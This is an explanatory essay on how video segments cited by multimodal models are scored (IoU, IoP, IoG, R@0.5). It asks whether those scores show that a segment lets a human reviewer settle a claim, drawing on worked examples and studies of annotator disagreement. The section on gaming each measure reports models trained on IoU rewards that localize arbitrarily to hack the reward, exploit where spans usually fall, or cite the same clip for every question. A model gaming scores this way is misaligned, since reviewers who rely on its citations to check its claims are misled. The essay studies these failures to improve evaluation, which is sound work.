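# Temporal IoU and evidence sufficiency: scoring the video segments that models cite to reviewers

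## How cited video segments are scored, and what a reviewer needs from them

Many multimodal models, which take in video as well as text, can answer a question about a recording and give the start and end times of the part that supports the answer. This is called *temporal grounding*. Since 2017, researchers have mostly measured it by how much the model's interval overlaps with one that a human annotator marked as correct. Overlap is a sensible way to rank models, but it is less clear how much the score helps a person who has to check one of the model's claims.

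### The reviewer's task

A reviewer checks claims that a model makes about video. The video may be long, or another model may have generated it, in which case the claims are often about its faults. The model cites a segment of the video with each claim. The reviewer watches the segment, then accepts the claim, rejects it, or searches the rest of the video if the segment isn't enough to decide.

Citing segments can save reviewers a lot of viewing time. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) reports that in CG-Bench, one of the benchmarks it uses, the average video runs for about 28 minutes and the average annotated moment for about 20 seconds. A reviewer who could rely on citations of that length would have roughly an eightieth of the footage to watch. Every "look further" reduces the saving, and a segment that misleads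 the reviewer does more harm than that. *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026), a survey of systems that choose which parts of a video to inspect, warns that an answer can be plausible and still rest on evidence from the wrong moment. It adds that most benchmarks still emphasize final success at the task.

In the first of two invented cases, a camera above a packing table records for ten minutes. From 60 to 90 seconds, a worker handles a package, picking it up, turning it over and putting it on a scale. Between 84 and 86 seconds, the worker peels off the address label and presses on a different one. The label faces the camera only during those two seconds. The model claims that the worker switched the label.

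The other video, made by a video generator, shows a kitchen for one minute. At 5 seconds a cup stands on the table. At 40 seconds the table is bare, though nobody has touched the cup. The model claims that the cup disappears without cause. No single frame shows this fault, because a table looks ordinary with or without a cup. Deng and colleagues describe a general class of questions that no single salient frame or segment can answer, including whether an object changed state.

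### The scores

Write P for the cited segment (the prediction) and G for the annotated span (the "ground truth", as the field calls it), and let vertical bars stand for length in seconds. Suppose the annotator marked the whole handling scene, 60 to 90 seconds, and the model cites 70 to 95 seconds. The two intervals share the 20 seconds from 70 to 90. Between them they cover the 35 seconds from 60 to 95. Three ratios follow, which Li and colleagues define in the same way:

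- Intersection over union: IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G| = 20/35 ≈ 0.57
- Intersection over prediction: IoP = |P ∩ G| / |P| = 20/25 = 0.80
- Intersection over ground truth: IoG = |P ∩ G| / |G| = 20/30 ≈ 0.67

IoP is a kind of precision. Of the 25 seconds that the reviewer would watch, four fifths lie inside the annotated span. IoG is a kind of recall, and here a third of the annotated span is missing from what the reviewer would see. IoU combines the two, and the link is exact:

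1/IoU = 1/IoP + 1/IoG − 1

With the numbers above, 1.25 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.75, and 1/1.75 is 0.57 again. IoU can therefore never be higher than the lower of the other two.

A benchmark needs to summarize scores across many queries. Mean IoU is the average over all N queries, (1/N) Σ IoUᵢ. R@0.5 is the share of queries whose top prediction has an IoU of at least 0.5. For example, suppose a second query joins the packing-table one, with an annotated span from 10 to 20 seconds and a cited segment from 16 to 26. They overlap for 4 seconds and their union is 16 seconds, so the IoU is 0.25. Over the two queries, mean IoU is (0.57 + 0.25)/2 = 0.41 and R@0.5 is 50%. If the model improved to an IoU of 0.49 on the second query, mean IoU would rise to 0.53 but R@0.5 would stay at 50%.

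### Where IoU came from, and why it stayed

The ratio was used in object detection before it was used to score video segments. In object detection, a program draws a box around each object in a photograph. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, Everingham and Winn (2007) accept a predicted box only if the area it shares with the annotated box, divided by the area of their union, exceeds 50%.

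Temporal action detection, the task of finding when actions from a fixed list occur in a video, used the same ratio with seconds in place of pixels. Under the rules in *The THUMOS Challenge on Action Recognition for Videos "in the Wild"* (2016), a detected interval is correct if its IoU with an annotated one is above a threshold. The organisers reported results at five thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.5, because they considered the definition of an action's boundaries "somewhat subjective". The strictest of these, 0.5, later became the usual threshold.

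*TALL* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2017) dropped the fixed list of actions and let the query be any sentence. Its metric, "R@n, IoU=m", is the share of queries for which at least one of the top n predictions has an IoU larger than m. Gao and colleagues adapted the metric from work on finding objects in images from a verbal description. R@0.5 is the case with n = 1 and m = 0.5. (*TALL* requires an IoU above 0.5, while later papers often use "at least 0.5", but the difference only matters for an exact tie.) Researchers usually set n to 1, 5 or 10 and m to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, according to *A Survey on Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (Lan, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). Only n = 1 matters to a reviewer who receives one segment.

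In their 2017 work, Gao and colleagues required each training clip to have an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated span and less than a fifth of its length outside that span (an IoP over 0.8, in the terms used above). They explain the second requirement with a clip that has an IoU of about 0.5 with its sentence but also includes material belonging to the next sentence. So they already saw that a clip can pass the IoU threshold and still contain a good deal of other material.

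The other detail is that they took their annotated spans from existing activity times. To build Charades-STA, a test set still in wide use, they split the written descriptions of videos into short sentences, matched these by keyword to activities that already had start and end times, and gave each sentence the times of its activity. Two of the authors then checked the pairs. These spans mark when an activity is going on, and nobody chose them as the stretches of video that would convince a doubter.

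Still, there are good reasons to use IoU. Once an annotator has marked the correct span, a laboratory can compute scores for thousands of predictions without anyone watching the video again. Testing whether segments convince people requires someone to watch every segment, and to watch new ones whenever the model changes its citations.

IoU also falls both when the model leaves time out and when it adds time, so a model can't score well by citing far too much or far too little. A model that cites all ten minutes of the packing-table video would score 1 on a benchmark that used only IoG, but its IoU is 30/600, or 0.05. A model that cites a single second of the handling scene would score 1 on a benchmark that used only IoP, but its IoU is about 0.03.

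The third reason is that a shared measure lets readers compare results between papers. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, reports that PASCAL VOC, which supplied standard images and evaluation procedures, became accepted as the benchmark for object detection. Temporal grounding got a similar common scale. Lan and colleagues list an R@0.5 of 23.6% on Charades-STA for the 2017 system from Gao's group. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, by Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports 48.0% on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal model, and a gain of 20 points for VideoChat-R1, a version that other researchers had trained further with IoU as the reward. The 2017 and 2026 scores are not perfectly comparable, because the earlier test set had 4,233 sentences and the later one has 3,720.

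### What a viewer can decide

The formulas compute a score from two pairs of times, without using the claim. The same times give the same score whether the reviewer has to check that the worker handled the package or that the worker switched the label. We need to define sufficient evidence by what a viewer can decide about the claim from the segment.

A segment is *sufficient* for a claim if a viewer who sees only that segment can correctly decide whether the claim is true, as someone who had watched the whole video would. Without the correctness requirement, a clip that misled every viewer would count as sufficient. A segment can also be sufficient to reject a claim. If the model claims that the worker switched the label, and the segment plainly shows the worker smoothing down the old one, the reviewer can reject the claim. Sufficiency depends on both the segment and the claim. For example,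 the stretch from 60 to 80 seconds is sufficient for "the worker handled the package" but not for "the worker switched the label".

A segment is *necessary* if viewers can't decide the claim from the rest of the video. The *decisive moment* is the necessary part of the video, which for the label is the two seconds from 84 to 86. It may well not be sufficient, because two seconds of fingers and paper in close-up might leave the reviewer unsure which package this is. A few more seconds on either side would clear that up.

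An *evidence set* is a group of segments that together suffice but would not if any one were removed. For the claim that the cup is gone, the early shot and the late shot form such a set. For the stronger claim that it disappeared *without cause*, the reviewer must also see enough of the time in between to rule out that a hand took it away.

A claim can have more than one evidence set, which makes it harder to say what evidence is necessary. Suppose the packing-table camera had also caught the old address clearly at 62 seconds and the new one at 89. The reviewer could then decide from either the switch itself or the before-and-after pair. Since each is enough without the other, no part of the video is necessary, and the claim strictly has no decisive moment. If an annotator marked only the switch and a model cited only the pair, both would have chosen good evidence, but the model's IoU would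 be zero.

### Overlap, sufficiency and reliance

Three questions about a cited segment are easy to confuse: whether it overlaps the annotation, whether it settles the claim, and whether the model relied on it.

IoU measures overlap with the annotated segment exactly, but the score is only as good as the annotation, which can be less reliable than it seems. Li and colleagues examined their model's failures on ActivityNet Captions, a set of annotated web videos, and found that annotators had often marked only one occurrence of an event that happens several times. They were explaining their own weakest result, so they had a motive to blame the labels, but the explanation is plausible. A model that cites another, equally good occurrence gets no credit. Conversely, a segment can have a high IoU and still not be sufficient evidence, because it misses the decisive moment.

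Neither the annotation nor the reviewer's verdict can show whether the model *relied* on the segment, because that depends on the model's inner workings. A model may cite the right seconds by habit. Jin and colleagues report that a fixed rule, which always cites the first ten seconds without looking at the video, reaches two thirds of the R@0.5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Charades-STA. To test reliance, they change the video. In one test, they move the event's frames to another place in the video and check whether the model's interval moves with them, which shows whether those frames are enough for the model to place its answer. In another, they black out the event's frames and compare the loss in performance with that from blacking out the same number of frames elsewhere, which shows whether the model needs them. These tests measure whether frames are enough or needed for a model, whereas sufficiency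 and necessity, as defined above, are properties of segments for a viewer. A segment can therefore be sufficient for a reviewer even if the model did not use it.

To judge a single claim, a reviewer hardly needs to know whether the model relied on the segment it cited. If the segment shows the worker switching the label, the worker switched it, however the model came to cite those seconds. Reliance matters when the reviewer decides how closely to check the next claim, because a model that picks segments by where events usually happen will keep its good record only as long as they keep happening there.

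Different kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and some reach only one of them.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on intervals | Whether overlap and sufficiency *can* come apart, and by how much; it cannot show how often they do |
| Studies of people who mark or judge segments | How exact an annotated span is, and how far viewers' judgements follow overlap |
| Tolerance windows (allowed time errors) in other fields | How large an error practitioners forgive when they compare a cited time with an annotated one |
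| Benchmarks that score answer and segment together | How often a right answer comes with an overlapping segment |
| Clip-only tests, where the viewer gets the cited segment and nothing else | Whether the segment settles the claim |
| Masking tests, where the experimenter hides the evidence frames from the model | Whether the model's answer depends on them |

The clip-only test comes closest to the reviewer's own situation, but its result applies only to the viewer tested. Many experimenters use a second model as the viewer because it is cheap, but that model may miss a label that a person would easily read. It may also infer the answer from the wording of the claim, so a high score means little unless the same viewer has also been tested on the same claims without the video.

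## What calculation shows: high overlap without the decisive moment, and the reverse

Arithmetic is enough to show how far overlap and sufficiency can diverge. The example is another package on the same packing table. The worker handles it from 100 to 130 seconds and switches the label between 128 and 129 seconds. As before, the label faces the camera only during the switch. The annotator marked the whole handling scene, and the model's claim is that the worker switched the label. We assume that a viewer who sees the switch, with a second of the scene on either side, can tell which package it is and what happened to it.

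Here are three segments that a model might cite:

| Cited segment | IoU | IoP | IoG | Sufficient? | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–126 s | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | No | 26 s |
| 127–130 s | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Yes | 3 s |
| 70–190 s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Yes | 120 s |

The first segment stops two seconds before the switch. A reviewer who watches it sees 26 seconds of a worker handling a package, then either searches the rest of the video or, worse, concludes that the model made up the switch. The 127–130 segment shows the switch in three seconds. The two-minute segment also shows it, but the reviewer has to watch four times as much video as the annotator marked.

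A useful score would rank both sufficient segments above the insufficient one, 100–126. IoU ranks 100–126 first, and it is the only one of the three that counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. IoP gives 100–126 and 127–130 the same perfect score and ranks the two-minute segment last. IoG ranks the two-minute segment first but scores 100–126 far above 127–130.

Combining IoP and IoG doesn't help either. The insufficient segment has the same IoP as the three-second one and scores higher on IoG, so any formula that combines the two and never falls when either rises must score the insufficient segment at least as high. IoU and every weighted average of IoP and IoG are such formulas. These ratios don't record where in the span the switch happens, so no function of them can recover it.

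### What a threshold guarantees

The example is extreme, so it is worth asking how much an IoU score guarantees in general. Suppose a segment has an IoU of at least t. The shared time |P ∩ G| equals the IoU multiplied by the union, and the union is at least as long as the annotated span. So

|P ∩ G| ≥ t · |G|

The segment covers at least a fraction t of the annotated span. At t = 0.5, that is half the span, or 15 seconds of the handling scene. The bound can't be improved, because a segment inside the span that covers exactly half of it has an IoU of exactly 0.5.

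The threshold doesn't determine which half. An unbroken segment can omit time only at the ends of the span, so at threshold t a passing segment can omit at most a fraction 1 − t from either end. For thresholds above 0.5, every passing segment must therefore include a middle portion that makes up 2t − 1 of the span. At 0.7 this is the middle 40%, which in the example runs from 109 to 121 seconds. At 0.9 it is the middle 80%, from 103 to 127 seconds, and the switch is still outside it. The threshold would have to be above 0.93 for every passing segment to show some of the switch, and about 0.97 for every passing segment to show all of it.

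At 0.5 the protected middle shrinks to a single instant, the midpoint of the span. A segment can pass and miss any decisive moment that doesn't straddle that instant. Even straddling it guarantees little. If the decisive moment ran from 114 to 118 seconds, the segment from 100 to 115 would pass with an IoU of 0.5 and show one second of the four. (A citation made of several intervals has no protected middle at all, since it can leave a gap anywhere.)

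How often this happens depends on where decisive moments fall. If a very brief one were equally likely to fall at any instant of the span, its chance of lying inside the segment would equal the IoG, which is at least one half for a segment that passes an IoU threshold of 0.5. But many claims are about how something ends, such as whether the cup fell or the worker put the right label on. A model whose segments tend to end too early would miss the decisive moments for those claims far more often than its average coverage suggests.

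The 0.5 threshold is still in use. *CineMME* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, counts a predicted segment as a true positive when its IoU is at least 0.5. *RAVEN* (2025) describes a model that locates rule violations in advertising videos, a task close to the reviewer's. During training, the model's main reward is 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The stated reason is robustness to noise in the annotations, which is fair, since rewarding exact boundary matches would partly teach the model the annotators' mistakes. But if the forbidden content appears only in the last seconds of a marked scene, a segment that covers the first 60% of the scene earns the full main reward. A second reward, with a smaller weight, grows as the two boundaries approach the annotated ones, so training still pushes the model towards the missing part, but less strongly.

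Requiring full coverage, an IoG of 1, would solve the problem only if the annotated span is enough to decide the claim. In that case the cited segment is enough too, as long as it doesn't include so much extra footage that the viewer misses the decisive second. But the span may be too short. If the annotator had stopped at 127 seconds, when the worker put the package back on the table, and had treated the relabelling as a separate activity, a model that cited 100 to 127 seconds would get a perfect score on all three measures. The reviewer still wouldn't see the switch. Labelling mistakes can have the same effect. Li and colleagues attribute some failures to wrong labels in ActivityNet Captions, including one for the query "The woman then lights a candle." A segment that covered the whole of a wrongly placed span would get a perfect score but wouldn't help a viewer who wanted to see the candle.

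### Short spans and long ones

The same timing error costs much more on a short span than on a long one. Suppose a model gets the length L of a span right but places its segment d seconds too early or too late. As long as d is less than L, the two intervals share L − d seconds and together cover L + d, so

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

Setting this equal to t and solving for d gives the largest shift that still passes, L(1 − t)/(1 + t). At t = 0.5, this is a third of the span, so a one-second event fails once the shift exceeds a third of a second, or about eight frames of ordinary video. A 30-second span shifted by one second still has an IoU of 29/31, or 0.94.

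Added context works in a similar way. If the segment contains the whole span plus c seconds on each side, then

IoU = L / (L + 2c)

IoU stays at or above 0.5 as long as c, the context on each side, is at most half the span. A one-second event with a second of context on each side scores 0.33 and fails, while a 30-second span with the same context scores 0.94. Reviewers usually want that context, and they want it most for short events, where it lowers the score most.

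If the segment instead leaves out c seconds at each end, its IoU is (L − 2c)/L. With L = 30 and c = 3, adding context gives 0.83 and trimming gives 0.80. The scores are nearly the same, although the padded segment (97 to 133 seconds) shows the label switch and the trimmed one (103 to 127) doesn't. A 3-second shift in either direction gives an IoU of 0.82, whether the segment contains the switch (103 to 133) or misses it (97 to 127).

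The next table applies the formulas to the average span lengths in several datasets. *DiffGround* (Lee, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the length for NExT-GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday videos with the supporting segments marked. The other lengths come from Li and colleagues. NaQ is a large training set of first-person video, and Ego4D-NLQ is a benchmark that also uses first-person video.

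| Dataset | Average span | IoU after a 1 s shift | Largest shift that passes at 0.5 | IoU with 2 s added on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaQ | 1.1 s | 0.05 | 0.4 s | 0.22 |
| NExT-GQA | 6.7 s | 0.74 | 2.2 s | 0.63 |
| Charades-STA | 7.8 s | 0.77 | 2.6 s | 0.66 |
| Ego4D-NLQ | 10.7 s | 0.83 | 3.6 s | 0.73 |
| CG-Bench | 19.8 s | 0.90 | 6.6 s | 0.83 |
| ActivityNet Captions | 40.2 s | 0.95 | 13.4 s | 0.91 |

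These scores are for one span of average length, and real datasets mix long and short spans. Still, a shift of 13 seconds passes on a typical ActivityNet span, while a shift of half a second fails on a typical NaQ span. The same R@0.5 on two datasets therefore doesn't mean the same accuracy in seconds. *Efficient Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos with Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2023) calls mean IoU "particularly challenging for short video moments." The difficulty comes partly from the formula and not only from the videos.

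Some researchers add context to a segment before using it to answer a question. Li and colleagues use their grounding model to pick the part of a long video that a second model uses to answer a question. If that part is shorter than 32 seconds, they widen it from its centre to 32 seconds. In QaEgo4D, one of the benchmarks they use, the average annotated moment lasts 13 seconds. If the grounding model found such a moment exactly, widening it would reduce the IoU from 1 to 13/32, or 0.41. The citation would then fail a threshold of 0.5 even though it still contained all the evidence. Li and colleagues don't say why they widen the segments, but it may have to do with the 32 frames they sample from each one rather than with any view about context.

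If annotators marked only the decisive moment, IoU would rank the segments in the label example correctly. Suppose the annotated span were 128 to 129 seconds. The three-second segment would then have an IoU of 0.33, the two-minute one 0.01 and the insufficient one 0, which is the order a reviewer would choose. But even the three-second segment would fail the 0.5 threshold. With annotation this tight, a fixed IoU threshold rejects nearly every segment with enough context to be comfortable to watch. The IoG scores would be 1, 1 and 0, which match sufficiency exactly.

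### How a model can game each measure

The examples so far have been honest errors. A model can also score well on each measure without finding the evidence, even without intending to, because training towards a score can produce this behavior by itself.

IoP is the easiest metric to score well on, because even a single timestamp inside the annotated span gets a perfect score, as Lee and colleagues point out. Their experiments show that short segments can score high on IoP and low on IoU. Their system first picks a few frames that match the question and the expected action, then widens the segment to cover the whole stretch of action around those frames. On NExT-GQA, widening lowers mean IoP from 46.1% to 42.7% and raises mean IoU from 19.9% to 25.5%. On STAR, another benchmark of questions about everyday activities, widening barely changes the share of segments with an IoP of at least 0.5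 (52.2% before, 51.9% after) but raises the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 7.7% to 20.1%.

Lee and colleagues consider the widened segments better because they capture the full event. Whether they are better for a reviewer depends on the claim. Lee and colleagues describe the frames chosen in the first step as highly discriminative, and a few such frames may be all the reviewer needs to see, or they may miss the decisive moment. In the label example, frames at 101 seconds and 128.5 seconds both have an IoP of 1, but only one of them shows the worker's fingers on the label.

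Mean IoU resists both tricks, because very short and very long segments usually score low. It is weaker against a good guess about where annotated spans usually are. If the spans in some benchmark all began at the start of the video and lasted between 6 and 12 seconds, a model that always cited the first 9 seconds would never score below 0.67. Real benchmarks aren't that regular, but some are regular enough. Lan, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, tested two methods that never look at the video. One samples a segment from the positions and lengths that are common in the training data. On Charades-STA it beat several trained models at a threshold of 0.7. (The fixed ten-second rule that Jin and colleagues tried works on the same principle.)

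The other method returns the whole video every time, so its IoU is the share of the video that the annotated span takes up. Lan and colleagues found that in ActivityNet Captions, 40% of the queries refer to a moment longer than 30% of the video, 20% to one longer than half of it, and 10% to one longer than 70%. Returning the whole video therefore passes on roughly those shares of the queries at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and at 0.3 that was competitive with the best systems of the time. To show that such guesses depend on where spans usually fall, they built a test set in which the spans fall in unusual places. On ActivityNet videos, the method that samples common positions got 13.6% at a threshold of 0.7 when the test spans resembled the training spans, and 0.1% when they didn't.

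They also proposed a corrected score that multiplies each success by two factors, one for the start and one for the end, each equal to 1 minus the boundary error as a share of the video's length. This lowers the scores of overlong guesses, as intended, but doesn't account for the label. If the packing-table video lasts ten minutes, the segment from 100 to 126 seconds has an end error of 4 seconds out of 600 and keeps 99.3% of its credit at a threshold of 0.5. The two sufficient segments score zero because they fail the threshold before the correction applies.

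Grounding models that answer questions can also cite nearly the same segment for every question about a video. In *What You Ask is What You Ground*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the segments that two earlier systems, NG+ and CRA-GQA, cite for different questions about the same NExT-GQA video. Those segments overlap each other with an average IoU of 85.7% for NG+ and 88.9% for CRA-GQA, while the annotated spans for the same questions overlap by only 21.3%.

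The usual scores hardly show whether a system cites evidence for the question or the same few seconds every time. One version of CRA-GQA had the highest mean IoP of the earlier systems in the comparison, 28.6%, and a mean IoU of 14.2%. The new system that Seo and colleagues built cites much more varied segments, which overlap each other by 28.2%, but its mean IoU is only 3.3 points higher, at 17.5%. A reviewer with three claims about one video would notice the difference at once, because the older systems would return nearly the same clip three times. Even the new system's overlaps follow the annotated pattern only loosely, with a correlation of 0.121.

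*VideoTemp-o3* (2026) warns that a model trained with IoU as the only reward "may localize arbitrarily to hack the reward." An arbitrary segment gets some reward if it overlaps the annotated span and no penalty if it misses. The paper proposes subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the IoU is below a threshold. This discourages careless guesses, but the penalty still depends only on overlap, so a segment that stops just before the switch keeps its full reward if its IoU meets the threshold.

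### When overlap is a good guide

Unlike a plain sufficiency test, an IoU threshold limits how long the reviewer has to watch. A cited segment P with an IoU of at least t can be at most 1/t times as long as the annotated span G, because the shared time can't exceed |G| and the union can't be shorter than |P|, so t ≤ |G|/|P|. At a threshold of 0.5, a passing segment is at most twice as long as the span, or one minute in the label example. A benchmark that required only sufficiency would accept a citation of the whole ten minutes. The two-minute segment, with its IoU of 0.25, deserves a low score for wasting the reviewer's time even though it settles the claim. But the 0.5 threshold also sets a minimum length of 15 seconds, which rules out the three-second segment even though it wastes no time.

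Enough overlap also implies sufficiency for claims whose evidence is spread evenly through the span. Suppose the claim is that the worker wore gloves while handling the package, and the gloves are visible throughout the 30-second scene, so any five seconds are enough to see them. A continuous segment with an IoU of at least 0.5 is then sufficient, because it contains at least 15 seconds of the scene. In general, if any unbroken stretch of m seconds from a span of L seconds would let a viewer decide, a continuous segment is certain to be sufficient once its IoU reaches m/L. For the gloves, m/L is 5/30, or about 0.17, so the usual threshold of 0.5 is more than strict enough.

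A high IoU is therefore good evidence of sufficiency under two conditions. First, the annotated span must itself be sufficient for the claim, which requires more than marking the right activity. Second, every passing segment must contain what the claim needs, either because the evidence is spread evenly across the span or because it lies in the span's protected middle. A long decisive moment that fills nearly the whole span comes close to meeting the second condition, because a passing segment must show a good part of it, though not always the part that matters.

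It takes more for a low IoU to be evidence that a segment is insufficient. The rest of the video must contain no equally good evidence, and no short piece of the span can be enough on its own. The gloves fail the second requirement, because a three-second clip of them might well convince the reviewer, yet its IoU would be 0.10. A low IoU is therefore almost meaningless when the evidence is spread evenly across the span, even though a high one is trustworthy.

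IoU and sufficiency agree when the evidence builds up second by second. If the claim is that the worker handled the package for at least 15 seconds, any 15 seconds of the 30-second span prove it, and anything shorter leaves it open. Among single segments inside the span, the sufficient ones are then exactly those with an IoU of 0.5 or more. The two measures disagree only for segments with a lot of extra footage, and for those the low score at least reflects the reviewer's lost time. IoU therefore suits claims that an activity went on for a while, which is also what the annotators of datasets like Charades-STA set out to mark. It is much less suited to claims about a switched label or a vanishing cup. The shorter the decisive moment is compared with the span around it, the less reliably a passing score indicates that the reviewer will see it.

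## Studies of annotators and viewers: how exact a boundary is

The calculations so far treated the annotated span as exact to the second, but another person watching the same video might have chosen different start and end times. If two careful people's spans have an IoU below 0.5, a model that copies one of them exactly fails against the other, so its R@0.5 depends partly on whose span the benchmark kept.

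### Several people, one event

*Localizing Moments in Video with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduces DiDeMo, a dataset of over 40,000 descriptions of moments in personal videos of 25 to 30 seconds. A description doesn't always determine exactly when a moment starts. For "The woman leaves the room," one annotator may start the moment when the woman turns towards the exit, another when her foot crosses the threshold. Hendricks and colleagues accept both answers as valid.

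To address this, their tool cut each video into five-second pieces, and annotators clicked on every piece that contained the moment. In a small trial, five users marked moments in ten videos with this tool and with an ordinary slider. Each annotation took about 26 seconds with the new tool and 38 with the slider. With the slider, the start and end points had a standard deviation of 2.49 seconds. Under the formula from the previous section, a shift of that size gives a 7.8-second span (the Charades-STA average) an IoU of 0.52, which barely passes. For a five-second event, the IoU drops to about a third. Ten videos are too few to make the exact figure reliable, but ordinary human variation seems to be enough to make a short event fail.

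Three more annotators then located each description, and Hendricks and colleagues kept it only if at least three of the four people agreed. They defined agreement loosely, counting two people as agreeing if their start points *or* their end points lay within one piece of each other. On the remaining descriptions, the best possible answers would score 74.75% on the strict measure, which gives credit only for picking exactly the same pieces as the annotators, and 96.05% on mean IoU. So people working in five-second steps mostly chose nearly the same stretch of video, but quite often not the identical one. Both scores overstate how well people agree, because the filter had already removed the descriptions on which they disagreed most.

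In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) also tested how well people do on the benchmarks. For 1,000 sentence-video pairs from Charades-STA and 1,288 from ActivityNet Captions, they collected five new spans for each sentence from a total of 77 crowd workers. A worker read the sentence, dragged two sliders to the start and end of the event, and replayed the selection to confirm that it covered only that event.

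On Charades-STA, a randomly chosen annotator's span had an IoU above 0.5 with the benchmark's span for 42.8% of the sentences. SCDM, one of the best models of the time, scored 51.7%. On ActivityNet Captions, the annotator scored 35.4%, and 2D-TAN, another leading model, scored 44.8%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models of 2020 were better than people at finding described events in video.

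Otani and colleagues then replaced the reference span for each sentence with whichever of the five new spans overlapped best with the other four, and rescored the workers and models against it. On Charades-STA the workers rose to 66.8% and SCDM fell to 34.5%. On ActivityNet Captions the workers reached 52.3% and 2D-TAN fell to 36.6%. Those models are now outdated, but the human scores are still useful. They suggest that when two people mark the same sentence in the same video, their spans miss the usual overlap threshold in a third to a half of cases. The true rate may be higher, since the reference here was the span that agreed best with the others.

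The models' earlier lead came partly from learned patterns in where spans tend to be. In Charades-STA, moments described with the verb "open" cluster at the start of the video and those with "leave" at the end. Otani and colleagues built a blind method that uses such patterns to predict a span from only the first verb of the sentence, and it beat several trained networks. On ActivityNet Captions, a network they trained on the sentences alone came close to the best systems. When they cut the test videos into short pieces and shuffled the pieces, 2D-TAN gave exactly the same answer for 67.9% of the ActivityNet sentences. The crowd workers didn't know these patterns and had to rely on the video.

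Some of the disagreement is about which moment a sentence describes, rather than exactly where that moment starts and ends. One ActivityNet video shows gymnasts repeatedly practising jumps. The workers marked different moments, and all of their spans fit the sentence to some extent. The benchmark's span shows three gymnasts, although the sentence includes the word "alone". The original annotators had written a paragraph about each video, so they knew what came before and after the event, while the new workers saw a single sentence.

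To allow for events that happen more than once, Otani and colleagues proposed counting a prediction as correct if it overlaps enough with *any* of the collected spans. Under that rule, a randomly chosen worker's span counts as correct for 83.3% of the Charades-STA sentences and 72.4% of the ActivityNet ones. The rule is fairer to a model that cites a different but equally good occurrence, but collecting the spans takes a long time. A worker took about eight minutes per annotation, so five new spans for each of the 3,720 test sentences in Charades-STA would take roughly 2,500 hours.

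### Length or place

Those five spans per sentence help show what people disagree about. In *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each span from Otani's workers against the median span of the other four workers. On Charades-STA, 67.2% of the workers' spans passed at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 44.0% when scored against the benchmark's span.

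Much of that gap comes from the difference in length. The workers' spans had a median length of 4.2 seconds, and the benchmark's 7.1. A 4.2-second span that lies wholly inside a 7.1-second one has an IoU of 0.59, which leaves little room for error at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. A worker's midpoint was typically 0.7 seconds from that of the other workers, and the benchmark's midpoint was typically 1.0 second away, so the two sets of spans mostly marked the same event. Xu and colleagues say the benchmark's spans are longer because Gao's group built Charades-STA by reusing activity times that include some seconds around the action.

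They also tried adding two seconds to each end of every worker's span. This raised agreement with the benchmark, Charades-STA, from 44.0% to 73.7%, but lowered agreement with the other workers from 67.2% to 51.6%.

On ActivityNet Captions, the same padding raised agreement with the benchmark only from 35.1% to 37.6%. A worker's midpoint there was typically 5.3 seconds from the other workers', so the disagreement was more about where the segment was. A single correction for length therefore won't fix the problem on every benchmark.

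### The same predictions under two sets of labels

One response to such uncertain labels is to make better ones. *TimeLens* (2025) presents revised versions of three grounding benchmarks, including Charades-STA. The revision corrected the start and end times where the sentence was good, and rewrote many of the other sentences. The new version of Charades-STA has 3,363 annotations, down from 3,720. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) calls the old labels noisy and puts the rewritten share at 66.3%.

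The corrections to the times were large. Xu and colleagues scored the old spans against the new ones for 872 sentences whose wording had not changed, treating the old spans as a model's predictions. Only 36.1% of the old spans passed the IoU threshold of 0.5, and 14.6% passed 0.7.

Jin and colleagues ran the comparison with real models. They counted 870 questions with identical wording in both label sets and scored the same predictions twice. Some of their results for R@0.5:

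| Model | Original labels | TimeLens labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on Charades-STA spans | 62.2% | 33.1% |
| TimeZero (Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with an IoU reward) | 71.3% | 36.1% |
| VideoChat-R1 (also trained with an IoU reward) | 71.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| TimeLens-8B (Qwen3-VL-8B trained on data released with TimeLens) | 43.2% | 62.4% |

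TimeZero scores almost 19 points higher than its starting model under the original labels but slightly lower under the new ones. Fine-tuning on Charades-STA spans gained ten points under the original labels but lost four under the new ones. Training had the opposite effect on TimeLens-8B, which scores 20 points below its starting model under the original labels and nine points above it under the new ones.

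Across nine configurations of the 7B models, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is limited evidence, because there are only nine configurations and all use Qwen2.5-VL-7B or a model derived from it. Their scores under the new labels also lie within about six points of each other, so some of the order could be due to chance. The reversal for TimeLens-8B is stronger evidence, since both of its differences are well outside the margin of error.

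The comparison also does not show that the TimeLens labels are correct. They may well be more careful, but they are still a second convention for marking when an event begins and ends, and being newer does not bring them closer to a reviewer's verdict.

### What one number can buy

Jin and colleagues also measured how much of the difference came from interval length. They took TimeLens-8B's predictions for the full Charades-STA test set, kept each interval's midpoint and set every length to 8 seconds. This raised R@0.5 under the original labels from 0.417 to 0.678. Giving each interval the exact length of its annotated span, which a real system would not have, raised it only slightly further, to 0.685.

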